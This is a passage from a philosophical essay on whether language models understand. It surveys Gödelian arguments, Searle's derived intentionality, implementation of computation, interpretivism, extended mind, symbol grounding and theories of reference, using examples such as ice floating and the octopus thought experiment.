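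Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if we consider only statements that some particular program never stops. He describes an imaginary system that asserts a statement of this kind if and only if it is true. This system can be certain of its own soundness without contradiction, because the sentence about belief that caused the contradiction isn't a statement of this kind. However, the system is infallible by definition, and no computer could do what it does. Penrose still has to show that mathematicians resemble this system rather than a computer whose methods are sound but that can't be certain they are.

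The argument may also rule out more than Penrose wants. Copeland reports that Penrose admits it works almost unchanged against "oracle machines", which are imaginary computers with a black box that answers questions no ordinary computer can. Penrose hopes that a new, noncomputable physics will explain the mind, but if that physics made the brain equivalent to an oracle machine, his argument would rule it out. He called this "rather alarming" and suggested that the right physical laws might not correspond to any oracle machine, but he didn't say what those laws would be like.

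### What machine-found proofs change

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, which undercuts the claim that programs can't reach hard mathematical results. It also weakens Feferman's contrast between the insight mathematicians use to find proofs and a mechanical search through every possible proof. Such a search would never have reached these results in practice, so programs must have other ways of finding proofs, whether or not we call them insight.

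But the proofs do not affect the argument from Gödel's theorem. Lucas had allowed that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly all respects. His claim concerns one special sentence for each machine, and a machine can prove any number of famous conjectures without proving that sentence. The proofs also do not settle whether mathematicians could recognise the soundness of a system that captured all their own insight, so the objection to the third step is as good as it was before 2026.

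### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, argue without using Gödel's theorem that machines will never understand anything. They develop the case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), and its main steps are:

1. A computer can emulate only what we can model mathematically.
2. The human mind and body form a single complex system, which a computer can emulate only in part, as a weather forecast only partly emulates the weather.
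3. Nobody can model will or consciousness mathematically, so machines will never have either.

The second step could be true even if machines can understand. Small measurement errors can ruin a forecast of what one particular atmosphere will do, and anyone trying to predict every remark a particular physicist will make next year would have the same problem. But another physicist can understand why ice floats without having the same body or brain, or being able to predict any of those remarks.

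Turing answered a related objection in 1950. The nervous system is continuous, so a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next, and critics inferred that a digital computer couldn't mimic it. Turing compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that is also continuous. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of pi. But it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, picking 3.14 a little more than half the time, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Turing was concerned with passing a test, but his point also applies to understanding, which requires the right sort of answer rather than the exact answer a particular person would have given.

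Whether a partial emulation can understand depends on what it leaves out. On a model-based or ability-based account, a machine could leave out digestion and most of the rest of the body and still understand why ice floats. If understanding requires consciousness or will, the case against machines depends on the third step. But people can produce things they can't model. Farmers bred better cattle for centuries without a theory of inheritance, and training gives a neural network billions of settings that no mathematician worked out. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call the result of such training "implicit" mathematics, as opposed to the explicit kind that mathematicians construct by thinking. So even if nobody can model consciousness mathematically, it doesn't follow that nobody can build a machine that has it.

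## Whether the understanding lies in the users

People don't set a neural network's parameters by hand, but they still choose what to ask the model and interpret its replies. According to Searle, a computer's apparent intentionality is "solely in the minds" of its programmers and users. If he is right, only people understand anything about ice, even when a model explains why it floats.

Searle also offered an explanation of why we are tempted to credit machines with understanding. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open and that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. According to Searle, we talk this way because tools extend our own purposes, so we find it natural to attribute our intentionality to them. Nobody takes the door's knowledge literally, and he thought we shouldn't take a computer's understanding literally either.

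### A sentence, a map and a thermostat

Searle's claim relies on the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Derived intentionality depends on interpretation, and printed words are the clearest case of it. The letters GIFT on a bottle mean "present" to an English reader and "poison" to a German one, and nothing in the ink itself makes either reading correct.

A map depends only partly on the people who use it. They decide that a blue shape stands for a certain lake, but whether the shape shows the bays in the right places then depends on the lake. A coffee stain with the same outline wouldn't be a map of the lake until someone used it as one.

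A thermostat seems to need people even less. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating, even if nobody is home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske and other philosophers hold that one state of the world can carry information about another independently of any mind. But suppose someone holds a candle under the thermostat, and the heating goes off in a cold room. The strip has responded correctly to its own temperature. We call the result a mistake only because someone installed the thermostat to control the room's temperature, so the standard it fails to meet comes from people.

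The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that a theory with this consequence can't explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. He added that the difference can't depend on the observer, because then anyone could decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) defends a version of the view that meaning lies on the human side. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a language model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and an output has no standing until someone takes it up. On this view, even better models would lack a position in a practice where others can challenge them and hold them to what they say, and no test of behaviour can show that a system has such a position.

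This seems right about accountability, but understanding a subject doesn't require holding a position. Someone without a medical licence may understand medicine very well. Readers also don't decide whether ice sinks in alcohol, and a reader who marks that answer wrong has made a mistake. Fenoglio could reply that people settled what "ice" and "sinks" mean. That is true, but a pupil in an oral exam also uses words whose meanings other people settled, and the pupil can still understand the answer.

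### Does a computer really compute?

Searle first used the Chinese room to argue that a program's formal structure isn't enough for meaning. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that the formal structure is itself something we read into the machine. Anyone who opens a computer will find voltages but no 0s and 1s. Engineers decide which voltage counts as which digit, and they could have built the same logic from water pipes or, in Block's example, from cats, mice and cheese. Searle concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer, and he compared it to being a chair. A rock may be shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as one until somebody uses it that way.

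John Searle said that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor. So many molecules are moving in the wall that some pattern in their movements must match the program's structure. If the wall is running WordStar, we learn nothing about a brain or a computer when someone tells us that it runs a program.

Putnam had already offered a detailed proof of a similar claim, which Chalmers (1996) examines in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Imagine a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that we watch from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can use "A" for all the states it passes through in the first minute, "B" for those in the second, "A" again for the third, and so on. With these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA,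 just as the machine does.

Chalmers answers that going through the right sequence once isn't enough for a system to run a program. The system must also be one that would have gone through a different sequence specified by the program if it had started in a different state or received a different input. Suppose a program doubles any number the user types. Someone could label three successive states of a wall "3", "doubling" and "6". But if the user had typed 5, nothing about the wall would have brought it to a state labelled "10". A calculator would have displayed 10 whether or not anyone was looking. The wall also did none of the arithmetic, because the person labelling it had to work out that twice 3 is 6.

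Block and Haugeland gave similar replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Block said Searle had ignored what would have happened in other circumstances. Haugeland said a computer must be able to write symbols and read them back reliably, which rules out chance patterns in a wall.

A rock with a clock and a dial attached would still count as some very simple machines, so Chalmers also requires a system's states to have separate parts that affect one another in the way the program specifies, as the cells of a computer's memory do. Faking this is still logically possible, but a fake with only three parts would have to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ within a hundred steps.

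Searle had conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. Preston points out that Searle's more fundamental argument was that being a symbol is never a physical property, so computation must depend on an observer even in a real computer. Chalmers grants only that most systems carry out several computations at once and that we choose which of them to describe. We don't choose whether a description is true, any more than we change the weather by giving the temperature in Fahrenheit. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, sees a problem for anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for a mind, because a system that carries out several computations could then have several minds. Chalmers accepts that this could happen in a computer that runs two suitable programs.

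Bishop (2002) raises a different objection in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, arguing that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a computer on one particular run. It may seem odd that states the computer never enters should matter to what it has in mind during that run. Chalmers mentions a similar puzzle of Maudlin's about whether a system's conscious experience would change if someone blocked a connection it wasn't using at the time.

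This worry is serious for consciousness but much weaker for understanding. Suppose a drug took away a pupil's ability to answer any question about ice except the one the examiner was about to ask. We wouldn't say the pupil still understood why ice floats, even though the pupil gave the same answer. How someone would have answered other questions is part of what we mean by understanding, or at least very good evidence of it.

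So a model that gives one answer about water and another about alcohol computes something regardless of who observes it. Searle could accept this and still hold that its computations are about ice only because of its users.

### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett agrees with Searle that machines have only derived intentionality, but he thinks the same is true of us. He begins with a soft-drink machine in the United States that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine's coin detector into a state, Q, which we take to mean "a quarter is here". Sometimes a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight also puts the detector into Q, and we call that an error.

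Suppose the machine is moved to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. If a Panamanian company picks the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, state Q now means "a quarter-balboa is here", and accepting a US quarter becomes an error, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

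Searle could agree with all this, since it is a textbook case of derived intentionality. Dennett then asks us to imagine designing a robot to carry us, asleep in a capsule, to the year 2401. It will have to find energy, avoid danger, bargain with rival robots and make plans we never thought of. If no artefact can have original intentionality, even this robot has only the derived kind, because we built it to keep us alive. Dennett points out that we are in much the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes living bodies as survival machines for their genes, so if the robot's intentionality derives from the purpose we designed it for, ours derives from natural selection, which "designed" us to preserve our genes.

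Dennett also concludes that there may be no precise fact about what a state means. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Its eye may have signalled a fly, which was false, or a small dark moving thing, which was true. We can ask what the signal evolved to do, but if that leaves two equally good answers, Dennett thinks no deeper fact will decide between them. He thinks the same is true of human thoughts.

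Searle answers that natural selection has no intentionality to pass on. It doesn't interpret anything, and we only speak as if it had purposes, as we might say that water wants to run downhill. A sentence can get its meaning from its readers only if the readers' thoughts already mean something. If those thoughts needed readers of their own, so would the thoughts of those readers, and so on without end. Dennett himself says that natural selection represents nothing, and admits that deriving literal intentionality from a metaphorical kind is awkward. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), by the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, argues that Dennett shows neither that our thoughts have only derived intentionality nor that the distinction between derived and non-derived intentionality is empty.

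Searle is right that thoughts, unlike signs, don't get their meaning from interpreters. A castaway can think about ice without anyone interpreting her. If natural selection gave her thoughts their content, it did so without interpreting them. But this creates a problem for Searle, because it means that a process with no understanding can produce states that are about things. We then can't deny that a machine's states have real content just because something outside the machine shaped them, or because they serve someone else's purposes. A child's thoughts are her own even if her parents had her so that somebody would inherit the farm. Even Dretske, who denied that ordinary computers have beliefs, had a theory that apparently lets a machine acquire real content by learning.

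The vending machine is also a special case, because Q does so little that the owners can easily change what it means. It would be much harder to change what the states of a model mean if the model can explain why ice floats. If the developers announced that its word "ice" now stood for cork, most of what the model says about "ice" would be false, including what it says about melting and freezing. This doesn't prove that the model's states are about ice, but it does show that its owners and users can't freely choose what those states are about.

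### ELIZA and its successors

People are often wrong about which machines understand them. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program whose most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and filled in a ready-made reply. If the user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. If it found no keyword, it could reply "Please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant.

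Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, later reported that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Searle's diagnosis fits ELIZA well, because the program's only information about mothers was a few rules for the word "mother", and its users supplied the rest.

More recent experiments show how much such impressions depend on style. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then pick the human. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, but only 36% of the time without that role. The role changed how the model talked but didn't add to its knowledge of the world. Judges also picked ELIZA, a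 program about sixty years old, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, which could explain far more, 21% of the time.

In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. About two-thirds thought it might have some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more to it. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers as saying that he has received hundreds of emails from people who had talked to a language model over a long period.

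These findings are a good reason not to trust a feeling of being understood. They don't show that the feeling is always wrong, since we also rely on it with other people, who usually do understand us. A safer test, which ELIZA would fail at once, is to ask questions whose answers we can check, such as what happens to the water level when a crew throws iron off a barge.

### Understanding as being interpretable

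Some philosophers accept interpretivism, which DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* defines as the view that to have mental states is to be interpretable in terms such as "believing" and "knowing". In Dennett's version, we take the "intentional stance" towards a system by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are reliable, the system has beliefs, and there is little more to having beliefs than this. On this view, a system understands why ice floats if we can reliably predict its answers to new questions by assuming that it does.

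The interpreter's conclusion depends on what they are allowed to know. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares two versions of the interpreter from the 1970s. David Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson's interpreter knows only Karl's behaviour. If Karl were Block's conversation machine, Davidson's interpreter would take him for a sensible person, while Lewis's could see that he was looking up his replies.

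Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems without first settling whether they have minds. He suggests that even a thermostat has "generalized" attitudes, since it represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* similarly describes language models as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour lets us interpret it as having the belief, whether or not it really does. We could likewise say that a model quasi-understands why ice floats. An interpretivist would say that quasi-understanding is already most of what understanding is, but Chalmers's definition doesn't commit him to that.

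Chalmers also argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. This makes sense if we are looking for something to interpret, because the same model can play a novice in one conversation and an expert in another, and no single set of beliefs would fit both. Congdon objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of these conversations and avoids the more interesting question of experience.

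Interpretivism might seem to place a machine's understanding in the minds of its users. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* mentions the common criticism that Dennett bases intentionality on a stance we are free to adopt or not. If understanding depended on that choice, a model could understand ice on Monday, when an engineer treated the model as an agent, but not on Tuesday, when she treated it as a circuit.

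Interpretivism requires only that someone could interpret the system successfully, just as sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything we do from the movements of our particles, and argues that they would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that we have beliefs. The requirement that the interpretation succeed also answers Searle's worry about hurricanes. Anyone can call a hurricane angry, but assuming that it is angry doesn't help predict where it will go. An interpretivist can therefore say that a model would still understand ice even if nobody were using it.

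The more serious objection, which DeVita makes, is that interpretivism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. An interpretivist can exclude the thermostat by requiring that ascribing beliefs to a system help us predict something that a simpler description doesn't, since we can already predict what a thermostat will do from its bending strip. Block's machine is much harder to exclude. Its table is too big for anyone to search, so in practice we could predict its replies only by treating it as a sensible person. An interpretivist has to accept that the machine understands or add a condition about how a system produces its answers. Adding the condition seems better, but it makes the view partly a model-based account, on which being interpretable is no longer most of what understanding is.

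### A person and a model together

Perhaps a person and a machine can jointly understand something that neither understands alone. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare a woman and a man on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She remembers that it is on 53rd Street. He has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts without question. They argue that the notebook does for him what memory does for her, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and part of his mind is outside his head.

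Adams and Aizawa object that thoughts have non-derived content, while the words in a notebook are about the museum only by convention. On their view, the notebook is a tool the man thinks with, not part of his thinking. Clark replied that ordinary thinking can use conventional symbols too. For example, someone may solve a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles, which stand for groups of things only by convention.

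The objection is less straightforward for a language model, because it is disputed whether all of a model's content is derived. If some of it isn't, the model looks less like an extension of the user's mind and more like a second mind, and we wouldn't usually say that someone's mind extends into the colleague she is talking to.

A student might be able to explain Euclid's proof that no finite list contains all the prime numbers, but only while a model is open on her laptop. Multiplying all the primes on a list together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. Its prime factors must therefore all be missing from the list.

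Her teacher asks whether the result is always prime. She types in the question and reads out that it isn't, because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The teacher then asks why Euclid didn't add 2. She reads out that with only 2 and 3 on the list, this would give 8, which has no prime factor except 2. When she closes the laptop, she can't answer either question.

Chen and colleagues would let us treat the student and the model as one distributed system, which could understand something even if neither part does. On an ability-based account, this system understands the proof. But the model could have answered the teacher without the student, so the pair has no understanding that the model lacks, and the student is only passing messages. Someone who needs pencil and paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers still understands multiplication, because she knows what to do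 with the digits and the paper only stores them. The student, however, depends on the model for the reasons behind the proof's steps.

A better candidate for joint understanding is a case where each side contributes something the other lacks. Suppose a lock has a surface area of 100 square metres, and the crew of a barge throw 7.8 tonnes of iron overboard. By the next morning the water has fallen 10 centimetres, and the lock-keeper asks the model why. The model calculates that the iron displaced 7.8 cubic metres of water while it was on the barge but displaces only 1 cubic metre on the bottom, which accounts for 6.8 centimetres of the drop. The keeper knows that the gate leaks about 3 centimetres a night, but hasn't told the model and can't follow its calculation.

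Together, the keeper and the model can explain nearly all of the fall in the water and answer questions about either cause, which neither can do alone. On an ability-based account of understanding, the pair therefore understands why the water fell, though neither member does. If the keeper later learns why sunken iron displaces less water, they will understand the fall without the model.

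## Whether meaning can be inherited from human text

The lock-keeper and the model can work out together why the water fell only if they use "water" and "iron" to refer to the same things. The keeper learned these words around water and iron, while a model trained on text learned them from other words. Many people doubt that anything could learn what a word means that way.

### The dictionary and the octopus

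Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990, and Coelho Mollo and Millière restate his best-known example in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). A learner who knows no language at all has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up the character for "ice" leads only to more characters, which have to be looked up in turn. The learner could continue forever, finding out which shapes follow which but never that one of them stands for ice. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think the models face the same difficulty, which they call the vector grounding problem.

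A dictionary is a poor stand-in for training text, which also contains stories, recipes and quarrels. In 2020, Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller gave an example that is closer to a language model:

1. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable.
2. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns how each castaway tends to reply.
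3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers one castaway in place of the other. This works for small talk.
4. The castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, or how to fight off a bear. The octopus has never met anything that these words stand for, so it cannot help.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes. The next year, Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that they meant the models join pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning.

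The fourth step is a prediction about behaviour, and it has failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a model may have been trained on hundreds of survival guides. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore drop the prediction and suppose that the castaway never notices the switch. The octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing in themselves, and the castaway seems to supply all the meaning. But this version relies on intuition alone, as the Chinese room does, and better answers from a model can't count against it.

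### Five things people call grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière find that researchers use "grounding" for five different connections.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "ice" to |
| --- | --- |
| Sensorimotor | The system's representations of how ice looks and feels |
| Relational | Other words, such as "frozen" and "water" |
| Communicative | What the other person in the conversation means by "ice" |
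| Epistemic | Entries about ice in a store of information |
| Referential | Ice |

They argue that only referential grounding can take a learner from the words in a dictionary to the things those words refer to. Even sensorimotor grounding links one representation to another, so it doesn't explain how the second comes to be about anything.

Havlík thinks a word's meaning is its place in a web of other expressions. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that indefinitely many webs are equally coherent, so something else must pick out the one that fits our world. If most people on a mirror-image Earth wrote with the hand we would call the left, and they called it "right", their books could match ours word for word. A reader who had only the books could not tell which planet they described.

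The relations between words may still give a learner most of what it needs to learn their meanings. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a small grid made of text characters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It seems to have learned from text how directions relate to one another, and to have needed only a few examples to match the words to directions in the grid.

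### Getting round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. People have already connected words to the world by perceiving things, handling them and holding one another responsible for what they say. Their texts reflect those connections, and a model exploits the patterns in the texts. On this view, a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", but not that Paris is the capital of France. It can only rearrange what people have written and cannot use the words to talk about the city itself, as a person can.

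The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a question to an answer. Let h be the situation of someone with a question, including what she already knows. On the human route, she consults written sources and interprets them. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that "a suitably idealised human" could get from reliable sources in this way. On the other route, she puts the question to a model and interprets its output, and P_AI(h) is the set of propositions she finds there. The output is sound when

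P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every proposition in the output also belongs to the human set.

Suppose Alice asks what the main inputs for photosynthesis are. The human set contains three propositions, one each for light, carbon dioxide and water. If the model answers "light and carbon dioxide", its output is sound but incomplete. If it answers "light, carbon dioxide and soil", its output is unsound, because the proposition about soil is not in the human set. Floridi and colleagues call any such extra proposition a hallucination. A refusal to answer gives the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so a model that refused every question would be sound.

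Soundness is different from truth. A model that repeats an error from its sources can still be sound, and a true answer can fail the test. When someone asked the payments company Klarna's customer-service chatbot for help with Python code, it gave correct code. Floridi and colleagues count this as a failure because nothing in the company's support material backed the answer.

It is less clear how the condition applies to a true result that nobody had reached before, such as a theorem first proved by an AI system. If the human set contains only what people have concluded, the theorem is outside it, and a computer-checked proof counts as a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues can avoid this because their human is idealised. Someone with unlimited time who never made mistakes could derive the theorem from axioms in a textbook, so the set already contained it. But the set then consists of whatever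 the sources support, including much that no person has ever thought, and a model could reach parts of it before any person did.

A new measurement differs because it could not be derived from old sources. Floridi and colleagues treat a tool's output as further content that the model consults. The idealised human could presumably read that output too, which would make the result sound again.

The paper's main thesis survives all this. A new theorem can consist of old words, and a model might have inherited the meaning of every one of them. But the formal analysis doesn't prove the thesis. The diagram has an arrow for experience from people to the world but none for models, because the paper sets it up that way. Adding one for models would not change the soundness condition.

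The thesis also needs a reason to treat people and models differently. Floridi and colleagues accept that someone who has never been to Paris can be connected to the city by reading reliable documents or by belonging to a community that knows about it. A model's training text includes the same documents, but Floridi and colleagues argue that people bring experience and responsibility to what they read. Opponents of the thesis dispute whether reference requires either.

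### Reference through other speakers

In the 1970s, Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke persuaded most of their colleagues that a name can refer to someone who doesn't fit the speaker's beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain why with the example of Luke, a student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but in fact Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text to a friend, "Peano" still refers to Peano, even though what Luke believes about him is true of Gödel.

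Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted that belief, his message would be true. But the message is clearly false, and it is about Peano. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Kripke imagined such a chain starting with a kind of baptism, in which someone names a thing.

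Putnam made a similar point about trees. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and have the same beliefs about both. If such a person points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have still made a mistake, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam thought this was partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts about what the word refers to.

Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's message with a trail of ants that happens to spell out the same sentence in the sand. The ants' trail isn't about Peano, because nothing connects it to him. A language model might train on the sentence that Luke read and then produce the one he sent. Bender and Koller assumed that the model receives only form, but the words it receives have a history. In Luke's case, that history was enough to make his message about Peano, even though he had no access to it and was wrong about what it traced back to.

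For Mandelkern and Linzen, the question is now whether the model belongs to the community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They don't claim to settle this, but they find the usual reasons for excluding models weak. Membership may require drawing the right inferences from a word, for example that an elm is a tree, but language models are best at connections between words. It may also require an intention to use the word as other people do. Neither Luke nor a small child thinks about speech communities, so any such intention must be very undemanding. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even deferring to other speakers requires an intention, and that models have none.

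Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows him text and sends the messages he forms in his mind. He gradually learns to use it, and writes "Get me out of here!" and remarks about Peano. Most people would accept that he is talking about Peano. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks reference requires having seen or touched things. It is weaker against Floridi and colleagues, because Izzy has a human mind and presumably wants to get out.

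### Libraries and new names

Perhaps a model's words can refer even if the model isn't a member of any community. The books in a library are full of words that refer to things, even though the library isn't a speaker. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology" like libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this comparison and add that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They call the resulting view bibliotechnism.

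When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. It also refers to him in every printed copy of the book, and even in a copy that a faulty photocopier makes by accident. No one has to intend the accidental copy to mean anything, because it is connected in the right way to an original that someone meant.

Unlike a photocopier, a language model also produces sentences that nobody wrote before. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that copies single words at random from its training text. Each word still refers, they argue, but the string as a whole means nothing, even if it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They then consider a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name chosen at random. If it turns the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful. The word "Plato" comes from one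 source and the structure of the sentence from another, and the program reliably preserves both.

A language model mostly produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish, so it preserves more than grammar. Lederman and Mahowald take this dependence as evidence that whole new sentences can inherit their meaning from the training text. Krzanowski's example is consistent with this, since a model trained on grammatical nonsense might be fluent but would still produce nonsense. Whether the output makes sense therefore depends on the people who wrote the training text.

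It is harder to explain how a name the model invents could inherit its meaning from human text. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them using that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text had called him that, so the model could not have inherited the name's reference from that text. A model could also draw a new picture out of text characters and name its parts, which did not exist until it drew them.

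A defender of bibliotechnism needs to find some person whose mind gives the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

| Who might supply the reference | Objection |
| --- | --- |
| Raters who gave feedback during training | Models without this training could probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer |
| The developers | If one team built a model to chat and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first team's model produced names that refer |
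| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process might produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | A reader can make equally good sense of a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand, which means nothing |

Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate for a human whose intentions make "Marion Starlight" stand for Robespierre, but that it would be simpler to suppose the model intends this. If interpretivism is right, and having intentions just means being well explained by them, this is evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald stress that such intentions would not require consciousness.

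But the description alone might determine whom the name refers to. Its words already have meanings, and "Marion Starlight" could refer to whoever fits them, just as a number issued by a hospital computer can refer to a new patient although no person chose it. This explanation needs no intentions, but the description has to fit one person better than anyone else. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. The description also credits Starlight with a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, and the most famous one was by Sieyès, who lived until 1836. Only the paranoia points clearly to Robespierre. If the name definitely refers to him, the model may have settled on him before it began. Or it may have settled on nobody, like the chatbot that played twenty questions without an object in mind.

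### Training as selection

On the views so far, a model's words refer because of where they came from. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states could also be about things. They start from theories of how brain states come to represent things. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. According to these theories, a state can be wrong once it has a function. For example, some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and natural selection preserved them because they did. When one of them fires and there is no edge, it fails to perform its function and misrepresents the scene. Learning can give states functions in the same way.

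Training changes a model's weights according to results, so it might do this as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most promising case. Suppose a state inside a model varies with the density of the solid under discussion. Raters prefer correct answers about whether a solid floats, and training strengthens the state because it helps the model give those answers. The state then has the function of tracking density, and it misrepresents iron if it marks iron as less dense than water.

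A lot depends on what the training rewarded. In the first stage, a model is rewarded for predicting what people write. Many people write that water drains from a sink in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. This is a myth, but a model does well at predicting their words by repeating it. If the model's states acquire a function this way, it may be to track what people write about sinks. Human raters in later training would mark the myth down if they knew it was false, but not if they believed it. Some training instead uses automatic checks, such as running code to see if it works, so nobody's opinion of the code affects the result.

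Lederman and Mahowald object that models produced meaningful text before they had any human feedback, so feedback can't be what makes the text meaningful. This is a good objection to a theory of what the words mean, but a weaker one to a theory of what the model's internal states are about. The word "ice" on the screen could refer to ice simply because people wrote it, while the states behind it might still need the right kind of training to be about ice. Floridi and colleagues object that any state of a model that tracks the world is "parasitic" on people who had already connected their words to the world. That may be so, but a pupil who learned about density from a teacher depends on other people in the same way.

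### Does understanding need the right history?

Even if reference depends on a word's history, understanding might not. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that seems exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both used the word "water" in the same way and had the same beliefs about it. But "water" referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had used the word for.

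Suppose each planet had trained a language model on its texts from that time. The texts match word for word, and both models have the same weights. The models differ only in what their words refer to. Each can correctly explain why ice floats on its own planet. If someone secretly swapped the models, users on both planets would still get correct explanations. It is hard to believe that the swap would make either model lose its understanding of why ice floats.

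Chen and colleagues give an example in which history seems to matter more. An AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. Sessions with another patient, Alex B., would have left it in the same state, but it has never met her. We may want to say it understands Alex and not Alex B., and only its history could justify that. Yet if Alex B. walked in and the program took her for Alex, its advice would suit her just as well. It would be mistaken about who she was, but it is much less obvious that it would fail to understand her.

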